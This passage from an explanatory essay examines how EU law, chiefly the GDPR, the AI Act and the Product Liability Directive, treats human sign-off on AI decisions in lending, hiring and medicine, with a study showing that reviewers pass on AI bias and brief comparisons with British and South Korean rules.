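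The scope of the ruling is less clear. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it relies on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave, and the CJEU set no percentage. Suppose two banks each refuse 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. Without the score, staff at the first bank would have refused 600 of those 980, while staff at the second would have refused 970 after reading the files. The score changed the outcome in 380 cases at the first bank and 10 at the second, but both banks appear to rely on it equally. This is probably an acceptable flaw, since an applicant can't find out which kind of bank she has applied to, and SCHUFA can explain the score in either case. A credit agency might also try to escape the rule by having its customers declare that they don't treat the score as decisive.

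It is also uncertain whether the ruling covers an employer that builds its own tool for ranking job applicants and has a recruiter approve every ranking. The broad meaning of "decision" suggests it does. But the CJEU stressed that SCHUFA's case involved three parties, and an employer that both produces and approves the ranking can't send the applicant elsewhere for an explanation.

A later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, strengthened the right to an explanation. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, describes the case, in which an algorithm judged a customer too unreliable for a phone contract. The CJEU required the company to explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles that had produced her result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to an authority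 or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The proposal doesn't define "solely", and the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026 don't include the change.

### Duties under the AI Act

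The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply whether or not a person approves each output. These systems include many tools for hiring, education, lending and law enforcement, which are covered in Annex III, and AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If an employer buys a hiring tool from a software company, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

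Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design and build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. An on-screen warning might satisfy this last requirement, but awareness probably isn't enough, since Green's review found that even training doesn't eliminate the bias.

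Article 14 mostly doesn't require sign-off. It would let an employer use a tool that rejects applicants automatically, provided somebody could monitor the tool and reverse a rejection. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this double check as disproportionate. Article 26 also forbids police to make a decision with adverse legal effects based "solely" on a match from recorded footage, and that word has already caused problems in the GDPR.

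The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight of an AI system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

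Articles 14 and 26 together include all of van de Sande and colleagues' four conditions for real review except time. "Support" could include time, but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so an employer might argue that a trained recruiter with 300 applications a day has everything the law requires.

The table shows who owes each duty. The AI Act's maximum fines come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*.

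| Rule | Who owes the duty | Main duty | Maximum fine for a large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | The organisation that controls the personal data | Avoid solely automated decisions, or provide safeguards | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act Article 14 | Provider | Design the system for effective oversight | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act Article 26 | Deployer | Assign capable people and monitor the system | €15 million or 3% |
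| AI Act Article 86 | Deployer | Explain a decision to the affected person | Left to national law |

Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a large company that breaches Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a recruitment agency with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. Each country decides to what extent public authorities can be fined, so a job centre might face no fine.

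These duties haven't taken effect yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws.

### An explanation for the affected person

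Article 86 lets an affected person ask the deployer to explain the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, it applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of" an AI output, so a clerk's approval doesn't remove the right.

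The right in the European Commission's *Article 86* is also limited to the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, and applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. Diagnostic software is usually high-risk because it is a medical device rather than because Annex III lists it, so most patients whose doctors approve an AI's diagnosis can't rely on Article 86.

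The starting date of the Article 86 right is also confusing. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the Omnibus delay as affecting a different chapter of the Act. But that chapter contains the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so a lender could tell an applicant that the right exists but doesn't yet apply to any system.

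BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, worries that it could become a formality. It wants the explanation to contain enough for people to recognise a breach of the Act, including a lack of effective human oversight, and complain to the national authority. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse. Suppose a recruiter has ten seconds per job application and never reverses the AI's rejections. A rejected applicant would learn little from being told only that a recruiter reviewed the AI's ranking.

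### Whether "you" are the human in the loop

McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, argues that the human in the loop the AI Act requires is "probably you". She complains that nobody says who this person is or how to enforce the requirement, and notes that companies often give the job to someone who already works there. She also argues that AI systems penalise the person who overrides them.

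This is plausible as a prediction about workplaces. An employer could easily buy a ranking tool and put a recruiter in charge of checking it. But she wouldn't owe the duties in Articles 14 and 26, and the authorities couldn't fine her under them, because she is neither the provider nor the deployer. They could fine her employer for assigning her without training, but the Act contains no fine for a reviewer who misses an error. A self-employed recruiter who uses the same tool may be both the deployer and the reviewer. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home isn't a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

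McClune's argument that the job is vaguely defined is stronger. Article 26 does not specify how many outputs one person may review or how often that person should catch an error.

An employer that describes its oversight as effective may still find it hard to fairly blame the reviewer for problems she couldn't have fixed. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a reviewer is effective only if she can change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, has control over her own actions and intends to reduce the risk. The first three conditions also make her morally responsible. If she had no means of knowing that an output was wrong, her oversight was ineffective and she doesn't deserve the blame. This seems broadly right, though a reviewer may lack knowledge only because she didn't open a file she could easily have checked.

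Control over one's actions includes the ability to pay attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job overseeing autonomous vehicles that is so dull a normal person's mind would wander. An employer could give such a worker excellent training and full authority without making her oversight effective.

### Whether reviewers correct a biased AI

Human oversight under Article 14 is supposed to reduce risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether it does. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could return or keep money that somebody had lent them. The researchers used the results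 to train AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used them and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

In the main experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to see grades from a fair AI and 477 to see grades from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how gender and nationality affected each applicant's grade. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well.

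The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and reversed with the generic AI, which also led to discrimination against Italians. So even reviewers who knew about the bias and could see it on the screen made decisions that shifted towards it.

But even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

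Reviewers can pass on an AI's bias without rubber-stamping its advice, even if they reject nearly half of it. Suppose recruiters choose between a man and an equally good woman 1,000 times, and the AI raises the man's chances from 50 to 55 per cent. Men would get about 550 of the jobs and women about 450. No single choice would look suspicious, and an auditor who counted overrides would conclude that the recruiters were using their own judgement.

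The follow-up interviews suggest one reason the warning had so little effect. The 13 professionals interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had the power to change the result but weren't necessarily trying to reduce discrimination.

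The experiment differed from ordinary sign-off because participants chose an applicant themselves instead of approving a finished decision. They also never met the applicants and earned only a few euros. People may follow an AI more closely when it makes the selection for them. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports an American experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates for interview and reproduced the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations.

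The EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team, concluded from the European study that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". Gaudeul and colleagues recommend clear rules for overrides and regular checks for bias in the final decisions. A regulator could read the word "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring providers to test how reviewers use a system, but the article doesn't describe such a test.

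### Who compensates an injured person

The AI Act's fines go to the state, so a person who wants compensation has to use other laws. One is the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.

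The directive also prevents the maker from reducing its liability by pointing to someone else's mistake. Suppose a defective diagnostic tool misses a tumour, a careless doctor approves the result, and the patient loses €200,000. Even if the doctor was half to blame, the maker owes the patient the full amount, though it can then try to recover some of it from the hospital under national law. The doctor may also be liable for approving the result. American developers may have a better defence, because they can argue that they only had to warn the doctor.

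The doctor's approval could still matter when a court decides whether the tool was defective. A tool is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given its instructions and foreseeable use. The maker could argue that a tool sold for use under a doctor's supervision needn't catch every tumour. The patient could reply that the maker should have foreseen that some doctors would have too little time to check the results properly. If courts accept the maker's argument too readily, the doctor's approval will still protect the maker.

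The directive is less useful when the injured person gave the approval herself, because a court can reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault. If someone lets an AI agent run a command that deletes her family photos, the maker could argue that she was partly at fault for approving it. The directive doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, so neither a programmer who lost work files nor a company such as PocketOS could claim under it. It also doesn't compensate people for discrimination or purely financial losses by themselves. OQ couldn't have used it to claim for a refused loan, though the GDPR does allow claims for damage caused by unlawful data processing.

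The AI Liability Directive might have filled some of these gaps. The Commission proposed it in 2022 but said in 2025 that it would withdraw it. The directive would have helped people suing under national negligence laws by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a provider's or deployer's fault had caused the AI's output.

But its preamble left out harm that resulted when a person considered an AI's advice and then made the decision, so it would have done little for most victims of a bad sign-off. The drafters reasoned that such harm was no harder than usual to trace to the person's action. This reasoning is doubtful, because identifying who approved a diagnosis doesn't explain why the tool got it wrong.

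### Britain and South Korea

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. A clerk who confirms every refusal within a second presumably isn't meaningfully involved, so the applicant would keep the rights that apply to solely automated decisions.

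The same law allows solely automated decisions more often than the GDPR does. In most cases, an organisation may make them if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. The main restrictions apply to sensitive information, such as health data. So British law is clearer than EU law about what human involvement means, but requires it less often before a decision takes effect.

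South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Businesses that provide high-impact AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, must have people manage and supervise it. Like the EU's law, it puts this duty on organisations and sets no standard for how many errors the supervisors should be able to catch. Affected people should also receive a clear explanation of the main criteria and principles behind a result, as far as technically and reasonably possible. That could reveal more of the framing than Article 86 does, because the criteria show what the system checked for. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or less than €20,000, and a business can't be fined for poor supervision unless it disobeys an order to correct the problem.

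### What the rules leave open

The AI Act doesn't protect employees from discipline or dismissal for approving a bad output or for overriding the AI more often than their managers would like. National employment law decides both questions. In Germany, for example, courts don't normally let an employer recover damages from an employee for slight negligence, and they usually divide the loss if the negligence was more serious but not gross. In such a dispute, a recruiter whose employer gave her no training could argue that the employer had violated Article 26 before she made her mistake.

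EU whistleblower rules also protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, so a recruiter who tells the authorities that nobody trained her to check the tool should be safe from retaliation. The rules don't cover her if she just rejects the tool's recommendations.

It is harder to find anyone with a right to contest the framing, meaning the choice of what to predict. Article 14 lets a reviewer disregard an output "in any particular situation", but only one case at a time. Article 22 lets an affected person contest the decision about her, but not the framing. The SCHUFA judgment comes closer to such a right by holding the agency that designed the score responsible for it. German law also requires the data in a credit score to be demonstrably relevant to the behaviour it predicts. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, will also have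 to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, but they won't have to give the people affected a say.

Suppose an employer buys a tool that predicts which applicants will stay for three years. A recruiter notices that it gives low grades to people who have taken time off to care for relatives. She can still advance the applicants whose files she sees, and she can ask her employer to change what the tool predicts, but the employer doesn't have to agree. A rejected applicant can complain to the authorities if she thinks the tool breaks the AI Act. If the tool has been properly tested and documented and doesn't discriminate unlawfully, the authorities may have no grounds to make the employer change what it predicts.
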